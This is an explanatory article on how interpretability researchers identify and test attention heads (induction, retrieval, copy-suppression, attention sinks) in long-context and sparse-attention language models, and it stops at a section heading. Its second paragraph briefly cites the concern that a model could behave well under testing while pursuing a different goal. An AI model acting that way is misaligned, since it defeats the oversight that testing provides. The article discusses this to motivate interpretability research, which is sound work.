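# Analysing attention heads in models with compressed, sparse and million-token attention

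## What attention heads do and how long-context models changed them

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. At each token of the input (a word or a piece of one), the head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the model's vector for the current token. A large model has thousands of heads. Since 2021 researchers have identified what some of them do, such as continuing a repeated pattern or copying a fact from far back in the text. Most of these findings come from running fairly short inputs through models whose heads could attend to every earlier token. The open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, often store less about each token, limit which tokens a head can attend to, and accept inputs of a million tokens.

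Part of the interest in attention heads comes from AI safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety training and adversarial testing, which work on a model's outputs, are not robust against a model that behaves well under test while pursuing a different goal. Behavioural tests can also confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. One reason for optimism is that people can inspect a model's internals, find the mechanism behind a behaviour and edit it. This is less useful if each new attention design breaks the tools. It has limits even on a fixed design, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a correct account of a mechanism does not automatically give control over the behaviour.

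### From tokens to the attention formula

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Within a standard layer, attention heads move information between tokens, while the other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each token separately.

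Take a single head at position $t$, and write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. Learned matrices turn these long vectors into shorter ones, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The current token supplies a query, $q_t = W_Q x_t$. Every token up to and including the current one supplies a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The dot product of the query with a key gives that token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

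$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponential makes every weight positive and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1. Three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0, after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, get weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to the size of the residual stream:

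$$\text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Attention mass is the share of the weight that falls on a token or group of tokens. The total is fixed, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If one token scores 10 points above every other token, it gets about 96% of the weight when there are a thousand others, but only about 2% when there are a million. This effect, called dilution, is one reason a finding from short inputs may not hold on long ones.

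### Where a head attends and what it copies

The query and key matrices affect the head only through their product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this the query-key circuit. The value-output circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from a token once it attends there. To show how separate the two circuits are, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model that has only attention layers, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity in the first run came from choosing where to attend.

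The separation also produces odd errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The query-key circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the value-output circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in one-layer models.

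A plot of attention weights shows where a head attends, but not what information it moves from those tokens. A head can place most of its weight on a token and still move almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads attended to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matched, so they preferred to plot each weight multiplied by the size of the value vector.

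### Two heads that continue a pattern

The best-known circuit of attention heads completes sequences of the form A B ... A with B. For example, if "Marie Curie" appears near the start of a text and "Marie" appears again later, the circuit predicts "Curie", assuming each name is a single token.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at the first "Curie" attends one position back and adds information about that token, "Marie", to the residual stream at "Curie". In a later layer, an induction head's query at the second "Marie" matches keys that contain this information. The key at "Curie" contains it because the induction head computes that key from the residual stream after the previous-token head has added to it. The induction head therefore attends to "Curie", copies it, and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

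A one-layer model cannot do this, since the second step depends on the first step's output. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence K-composition, meaning that one head's output changes another head's keys. They tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language could not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in their model attend to the first token of the input and otherwise do nothing.

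*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output raises that token's score. The paper also makes a much broader proposal, that these heads account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. The evidence covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. It is causal for small attention-only models but, as the paper acknowledges, mainly correlational for the broader claim in large models. The paper measures this ability by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th, in inputs of 512 tokens, which are about two thousand times shorter than a million-token input.

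### Ablation, patching and probing

A head can attend to the right token even when the prediction doesn't depend on that head. Ablation tests for dependence by removing the head's contribution and measuring how the prediction changes. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the network.

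*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used zero ablation on models that had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the input alone. With all induction heads zeroed, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, while a 3-billion-parameter model did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. This control is important because zeroing heads could have harmed the models in ways unrelated to induction.

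Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because some models contain backup heads that do little until another head fails and then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an internal state with one from a different run instead of deleting it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, uses two prompts. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, this time replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test does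 not detect components that represent only what the prompts share, such as the fact that both are in English, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses it.

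### Why the KV cache made designers change attention

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, every head in an ordinary transformer needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the serving software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token of the input.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model that stores 890 bytes per token in the part of its cache that spans the whole input, about 437 times less than the company's first model. At that ratio, a million tokens would take roughly 390 gigabytes under the old design and less than one gigabyte under the new one. DeepSeek adds that because attention now takes less computation, storing and moving the cache has become a more prominent bottleneck, particularly for agents, which work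 through long tasks and keep adding to their input.

The other constraint is the amount of arithmetic. Ordinary attention compares each token's query with every earlier key, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Developers have made four changes in response to the two constraints and the demand for longer inputs.

Long-context models store less per token. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of keys and values, and in multi-head latent attention (MLA), all heads rebuild their keys and values from one small latent vector. Both methods shrink the cache, but the number of comparisons still grows quadratically with context length, as Singh (2026) points out in *Not All Attention Is Equal*.

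Long-context models limit heads to a window of recent tokens. Sliding-window attention, as *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) defines it, keeps the formula above but starts both sums at $t-W+1$ instead of 1, where $W$ is the window size. The computation for an input of $N$ tokens then grows with $NW$ instead of $N^2$. In some layers, hybrid models replace the cache with a running state of fixed size, as in linear attention.

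Some sparse-attention models use a trained module, the selector, to pick a few earlier tokens or blocks for each query, and the heads attend only to those.

Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. Developers also change these angles to extend the range of positions a model can handle. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of context windows from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to a million and even ten million.

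### Which models use which design

Current model families differ in which of these changes they use. Llama 3 uses GQA. DeepSeek introduced MLA in its V2 model and kept it in V3, and Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 later adopted it. Sarvam used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model, so even models from the same company can need different methods of analysis.

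*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer. One merges the keys and values of several tokens into a single entry, and a selector chooses among the entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. A small sliding window keeps recent tokens available uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Compression makes attention weights harder to interpret, because a weight on a compressed entry no longer belongs to any single token.

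V4 also changes the residual stream, which carries several parallel vectors per token instead of one. At each layer, a matrix remixes these vectors in proportions that depend on the input. The matrix's columns sum to 1, so remixing preserves the sum of the vectors, and the additive picture still holds in that limited sense. But each layer reads its own weighted combination of the vectors, so tracing one head's contribution to a later layer requires following it through every remixing step in between.

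V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. The first two use only a sliding window, and the others combine a window with compressed entries selected from the whole input. Groups of layers share keys and values, and some layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the upper 20 layers, the keys and values for the whole input come from the output of layer 20, so they don't include anything later layers add. An induction head in layer 30 that attends beyond its window can therefore only match information that previous-token heads wrote in the lower half of the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports that DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the start, so no dense version exists for comparison.

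Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, is a hybrid of softmax and linear attention. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), its 48 layers are twelve repeats of one softmax layer followed by three linear layers. The model has no position encoding, and the linear layers carry token order through their running state. Upstage aims to handle more than a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of an all-softmax model.

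| Model | What it stores | What a head can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Keys and values shared among query heads (GQA) | Every earlier token |
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | One latent vector per token (MLA) | Every earlier token |
| GLM-5 | One latent vector per token (MLA) | Tokens that a selector picks |
| Ling 2.5 | Latent vectors (MLA) in some layers, a running state in others | Earlier tokens directly in the MLA layers only |
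| *DeepSeek-V4* | Entries that each merge several tokens, plus a recent window | Selected entries or all entries, depending on the layer, plus the window |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Merged entries shared across layers, plus a recent window | Selected entries plus the window; the window alone in two layers |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Keys and values in 12 layers, a running state in 36 | Earlier tokens directly in the 12 softmax layers only |

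Several leading developers of closed models do not publish their attention designs, so outsiders cannot find out which of these changes those models contain. Outsiders also cannot record attention weights in those models, so the evidence on heads comes from open models.

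## Finding induction, copying and retrieval heads

Researchers use five steps to look for heads with a particular function. They build a test input that requires that function, score every head on it, and set a threshold. They then ablate the heads above the threshold and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. Finally, they look at what the heads do on ordinary text. Different choices at these steps have produced quite different lists of heads for the same model.

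### Building the test input

The standard input for finding induction heads is a string of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used 50 random tokens and their repeat, and averaged each head's score over 1,000 such strings.

The standard input for finding retrieval heads is a needle test, which hides a fact (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used three needles, each with its own question and surrounding text, and placed each needle at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, which makes about 600 tests per model. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer the questions from its own knowledge,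 without reading the needle.

Three needles are a small sample. Wu and colleagues found that the average scores settle after a few tests, but this does not show that tests using a different kind of fact, such as a number in a table, would identify the same heads.

The needle test also assumes that the model answers straight away, but a reasoning model writes out its reasoning first. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, suspect that this made their detection less accurate for the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think. For Qwen3-8B, they switched reasoning off while scoring the heads.

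### The induction score and the retrieval score

Write the random string as $r_1, \ldots, r_{50}$ and its repeat as $r'_1, \ldots, r'_{50}$. At token $r'_i$, an induction head should attend to $r_{i+1}$, the token that came next the first time. The induction score of a head $h$ adds up the weight it places there:

$$S_{\text{ind}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha^{h}_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

For the last term, $r_{51}$ is the first token of the repeat. Yin and Steinhardt divide the sum by the total attention mass, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

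The retrieval score depends only on which token gets the most weight. As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if two things hold: the token it attends to most lies inside the needle, and that token is the same as the one the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$S_{\text{ret}}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

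Suppose the needle is "Maria keeps her spare key inside an old blue teapot", with one token per word, and the model repeats it in full. As the model writes "Maria", "spare", "key", "old", "blue" and "teapot", one head attends most to the same word in the needle. For the other four words, it attends most to something else. The head has copied 6 of the 10 tokens, so it scores 0.6. Wu and colleagues average these scores over all the tests, so a head that scores 0.6 in a third of them and zero in the rest averages 0.2.

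This definition has two weaknesses. First, a head with 90% of its weight on the right token scores the same as one with 5% there, as long as no other token gets more, although the two may move very different amounts of information. The top token's share can be small in long inputs, where dilution lowers every weight. Second, induction heads can also earn a high retrieval score. Once the model has written "Maria keeps her spare", an induction head will attend to "key" in the needle because that word continues the repeated sequence. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a head used the question to find the needle. The first token or two of the answer are a better test, because there is no sequence to continue yet.

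### Setting a threshold

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. In the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 models they tested, about 3% to 6% of heads were above this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The paper is inconsistent, however, because a chart caption gives the share as less than 5% with a threshold of 0.5.

Later papers have used different thresholds. Ma and Okazaki kept 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3-8B after pilot experiments. These thresholds gave them 40 heads in Llama and 79 in Qwen3. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, used 0.01 and attributed that value to Wu and colleagues. At that threshold, 18% to 26% of heads count as retrieval heads across the five languages they tested, including 183 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Two papers'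 lists of retrieval heads for the same model can therefore differ in size by a factor of four or more.

Other researchers select a fixed share of the top-ranked heads, such as the top 2% in Yin and Steinhardt. This makes models easier to compare, but it selects heads even when none in the model does the job, so an analyst should report the scores as well. The choice also matters in practice because cache-saving methods such as DuoAttention and RazorAttention treat retrieval heads differently from the rest. A score computed with dense attention may miss heads that matter once a model uses sparse attention.

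### Ablating the heads and choosing the control

Wu and colleagues found that masking the top 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. The errors also changed as they masked more heads. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, a model asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco still mentioned the sandwich from the needle but left out Dolores Park. With all the retrieval heads masked, it gave a fluent but invented answer, recommending the Golden Gate Bridge.

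Masking retrieval heads also lowered scores outside needle tests. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it reduced scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in two comparisons, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On knowledge and mathematics tests, masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model gave only an answer, but it reduced accuracy when the model reasoned step by step and had to refer back to the question.

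This is good causal evidence for literal copying in models with dense attention, on inputs of up to 50,000 tokens. It does not support the broader claim in the paper's title, because a model can also be faithful to a document by paraphrasing it or drawing a conclusion from it, and the retrieval score does not count either.

Comparing the results with those for random heads can change the conclusion. Patel and colleagues found that masking 25 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on Swahili mathematics problems by 29 points, but masking 25 random heads lowered it by 21 points, so the first result is weaker evidence than it seems on its own.

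Comparing against random heads does not control for heads that have two roles. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode a task inferred from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into runs where the examples' answers had been shuffled, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In seven of their 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

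Ablating induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help through the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test for each type of head, but spared any head that scored in the top 2% for the other type. In models above one billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered it sharply.

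Their result does not necessarily contradict the proposal by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because Olsson and colleagues measured something else, the fall in error from early to late tokens. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Researchers who say that a set of heads "drives in-context learning" should therefore state which measure they used.

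Some heads also change function during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly on induction earlier in training, but no induction head had started out as a function-vector head. A list of heads from one checkpoint may be wrong for another.

Ma and Okazaki used ablation to train models. For each prompt, they generated one answer with the normal model and one with its retrieval heads zeroed, then trained the model to prefer the normal answer. This should improve performance on long inputs if the heads matter for them. At 128,000 tokens, the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68. The same training with non-retrieval heads zeroed instead raised it to 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not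 depend on the choice of heads.

The evidence is weaker in Qwen3-8B. Masking retrieval heads raised the score at 128,000 tokens from 44.73 to 45.62, and masking random heads raised it to 45.86, though random masking lowered it at lengths up to 64,000. Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen3 spreads retrieval over more heads, so the remaining ones compensate. The pattern across their four models fits this explanation, but that is too few models to confirm it. They identified the heads on inputs of at most 5,000 tokens, so at least in Llama, heads found in a short test were useful at 128,000.

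### Retrieval without literal copying

Suppose a document says that a shop closes at noon on Sundays, and the user asks whether it will be open on Sunday afternoon. The right answer, "No", does not occur in the document, so every head gets a retrieval score of zero, even though some head must have moved the relevant information out of the document.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying condition. They measure how much attention the tokens of the question $q$ pay to the relevant passages $D^*$:

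$$S_{\text{QR}}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} \alpha^{h}_{t,j}$$

Zhang and colleagues call this score the QRscore and measure it while the model processes the question, before it generates any output. Computing the score requires labels for the relevant passages but no correct answer. They also replaced the artificial needles with 70 questions about long chat histories, in which the irrelevant passages closely resemble the relevant ones.

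In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads on this score were also among the top 32 on the copying score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely on the needle test, while masking the copying heads did much less damage, even though the copying heads had been identified using that test. Heads that Zhang and colleagues found at 32,000 tokens also worked on tasks of up to 128,000 tokens.

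They then used 16 of these heads to rank passages by relevance. On the chat-history task, the top ten passages contained 91.8% of the relevant material, compared with 85.3% for a method that used all the heads. *DySCO* (2026), a later method for adjusting attention over long inputs, adopted the query-focused heads because they generalised well across subjects and tasks.

Both scores measure where a head attends and ignore what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) introduces a method, LOCOS, that measures the writing. A head adds $\alpha_{t,j} W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream from each earlier token $j$. If $u_y$ is the direction that raises the score of the answer token $y$, the contribution of token $j$ to the answer is

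$$c_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\; u_y^\top W_O W_V x_j$$

LOCOS uses a single run of the model to contrast this quantity between tokens inside and outside the needle. In the Sunday example, a head that reads "noon" and raises the score of "No" would rank highly.

LOCOS was tested on NoLiMa, a benchmark of non-literal retrieval, with answers scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, mean-ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based method reduced it only to 0.292. Arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed at their normal level, so the ablation had not simply broken the model. LOCOS also worked with fewer heads than attention-based methods in Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1. However, projecting onto the answer token captures only a head's direct effect, so the method can miss a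 head that gathers information for a later layer to process.

Measuring what a head writes also distinguishes copying from copy suppression, in which a head lowers the probability of a token that has already appeared in the text. If earlier layers strongly favour a name from the text, a copy-suppression head attends to that name and lowers its score. On an attention plot, it looks just like a copying head. If the model outputs the name anyway, the head's retrieval score increases even though its direct contribution to the name is negative.

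Even literal copying can depend on more than the head that does it. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports experiments that blocked the surrounding tokens from attending to an entity's name. The model could still tell which entity the text was about, but often referred to it with different tokens (as if it wrote "NYC" for "New York City"). Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in one or two layers was enough to provide the information needed for exact copying. A retrieval score attributes the copying entirely to the head at the end of this process.

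### Heads that retrieve only for some tokens or languages

A head that retrieves rarely can have a low average score but still matter when it does retrieve. Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in Llama-2-7B were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain words or contexts. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test separately at each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 were active at some point.

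To ablate the active heads, they then ran the model once at each step to see which heads were copying, masked those heads, and generated the token again. This damaged needle retrieval far more than masking the same average number of top-ranked or random heads. The comparison favours the changing set, because the experimenter chooses those heads after seeing what they attend to at that step, while a fixed list relies on averages. It still shows that a fixed list of the same size misses heads that the answer depends on.

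Lin and colleagues go further and argue that even a much longer fixed list leaves out most of the active heads, but their overlap scores don't support this. They measure overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.35 with the 20 highest-ranked heads and 0.12 with the top 100. If about 13 heads are active, the overlap with a list of 100 can't exceed about 0.13, so a score of 0.12 means that the list contained nearly all of them. For this model and this test, a fixed list covering 10% of heads seems adequate, and a list of 20 is too short.

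Lin and colleagues could also use the model's final hidden state to predict which heads would be active, and they interpret this as a sign of internal planning. The correlation doesn't by itself show planning, since the hidden state and the heads' activity both depend on the same text.

Which heads act as retrieval heads depends partly on the language. Patel and colleagues ran the needle test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. All five languages shared 58% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 42% in Phi-3.5. They then wrote the needle and the surrounding text in one language, usually English, and had the model answer in another. A head scored a point when it attended most to the needle word that corresponded to the word the model was writing. They call the high scorers retrieval-transition heads.

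On mathematics problems in four languages, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.7% with no heads masked. Its average fell to 52.0% with 25 random heads masked, 38.9% with 25 retrieval heads masked, and 6.7% with 25 retrieval-transition heads masked. In English, which needs no translation, masking the retrieval-transition heads lowered its score from 73.2% to 3.6%.

The size of that last drop is a reason for caution about the name. Patel and colleagues examined problems that Qwen2.5-7B got right normally but wrong when either set of heads was masked. On a German knowledge test, 64% of the failures after masking the transition heads were repetitive or incoherent text, compared with 13% after masking retrieval heads. A model that can no longer write sensibly will fail any test, so the ablation shows that these heads are important but not that they carry facts between languages. The score for transition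 heads is also noisier than the copying score, because it relies on another language model to match words across languages. When checked against human annotation, 67% of those matches were correct.

### Can the weights alone identify the heads?

Long test inputs are expensive, so a method that needed only the model's parameters would be useful. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes one for models with rotary position encoding. The rotations make the matrix that determines where a head attends change with the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens. The score $\rho$ measures how large this change is compared with the unrotated matrix:

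$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R(\Delta)-I) W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation, $I$ the identity matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ the sum of the squared entries. The distances in $\mathcal{D}$ are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. A head with $\rho = 0$ cannot take distance into account at any of these distances. An induction head matches content wherever it occurs, so it should have a low $\rho$.

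In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads always had low $\rho$, within the lowest 7% of heads in TinyLlama and the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, that leaves about 300 candidates for ten heads. Bento describes a low $\rho$ as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that $\rho$ measures what a head could do rather than what it does on a given input.

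The method can therefore produce a shortlist but can't replace test inputs. The shortlist saves little work for induction heads, since one run on a short repeated string scores every head. It would save more for retrieval heads, but Bento did not test those. The score also can't distinguish between heads in a model without position encoding, such as Solar Open 2, where $\rho$ would be zero for every head in the softmax layers.

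### Looking at the head on ordinary text

The scores above all come from narrow tasks, except $\rho$, which needs no input. Anthropic can record attention inside its own closed models and has built a tool for checking what heads do outside such tasks. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it in *HeadVis* to find the passages of ordinary text where heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 attend most strongly.

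Earlier work on how the model breaks lines had identified one of these heads as a line-width head, which attends from one newline to the previous one and helps compute the length of the line. On ordinary text, the head also connected the parts of years and long words. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example, and the head attended from "776" back to "1". It also attended from "ability" back to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into three separate clusters, so these are fairly likely to be three distinct behaviours. Ablating the head to study line breaks would also disturb the processing of years and long words.

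Even the description of one behaviour was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in any of the examples.

Earlier work had found that the answer-selection head attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its label, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text and when it followed a dialogue between two speakers. In each case the head copied content that the model seemed to have marked as relevant to what came next. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour and answering multiple-choice questions is a special case of it. They are not sure, partly because they have examined only a handful of examples and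 partly because they have no description precise enough to test against the rest.

Ordinary text also revealed induction heads that the random-token test would miss. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched the vowel sound instead of the word, then copied the line break as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Most induction heads in early layers were literal, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely.

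The words in an attention plot can also mislead, because they don't show what information earlier heads have added at those positions. Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the residual stream at "a". The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together, and when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

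Luger and colleagues released the interface with a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, so others can make the same check. They have not yet applied it to long contexts, and they note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less.

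## Separating attention sinks from attention to content

In many models, heads put more weight on the first token than on any other, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. Sinks can hide heads that retrieve information from the text, and they make head scores hard to compare between models.

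### Why the weight goes to the first token

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head adds something to the residual stream even when no earlier token matches its query. It adds very little if most of the weight falls on a token with a small value vector.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker, a special token that many models place before the text. In the example measured, the marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. The head therefore adds a lot after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise.

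The first token is a convenient place for unused weight because every later token can attend to it. It can only attend to itself, so attention never brings it information from other tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. The first token doesn't have to be a special marker. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a fixed marker at the start, 65% of heads still gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

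### Why models learn sinks

One explanation is that sinks are a learned way for a head to do nothing. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested this by training two versions of an eight-layer model, differing only in training objective. One learned to predict every token, and the other only the final answer to a question. The first token received 31.6% of the attention in the model trained on every token and 4.9% in the model trained only on answers, while accuracy was almost the same. Heads that spread their weight evenly would give it about 4.4% on average in these 96-token inputs, so the model trained only on answers had essentially no sink.

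This fits the idea that sinks form because the model has to make predictions even at positions where a head has nothing useful to fetch. But the models had only about a million parameters, and the share of attention on the first token varied widely across three training runs with the full objective (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%).

Barbero and colleagues propose that large models have so many idle heads because sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer mixes this information, and after many layers the vectors at different tokens can become too similar to be useful. They found that changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B affected other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence marker.

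If sinks protect against over-mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer inputs. Barbero and colleagues found both patterns. The share of heads with an average first-token weight above 0.8 was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in Llama 3.1 70B and 78% in Llama 3.1 405B. In small models trained on equal amounts of text, sinks barely formed when the training inputs were 128 tokens long and became common with longer ones. These results are better evidence than the experiment with the changed word, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways.

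Other researchers have treated sinks as a by-product of massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in a few channels of the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these activations arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes them at a few tokens, often the same tokens that become sinks, and an MLP near the end of the model cancels them. In the layers between, attention normalises every token's vector by dividing it by its length. At these few tokens, the huge numbers dominate the vector in nearly fixed proportions, so the normalised vector is almost the same in every text. This gives the heads a nearly constant key that their queries can learn to match.

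Massive activations therefore help explain how sinks form in standard models, but sinks can exist without them. Sun and colleagues report that rearranging the normalisation suppresses the massive activations but leaves the sinks. Qiu and colleagues found something similar when they multiplied each value vector by learned factors between 0 and 1. The largest activations fell from 1,053 to 125 on average, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

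These explanations are compatible because they concern different things: a single head, the whole model and how the sink forms. There is a more serious disagreement about whether the sink carries any information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites work arguing that the sink carries global information that affects the output.

### Induction heads can use the sink as a pseudocount

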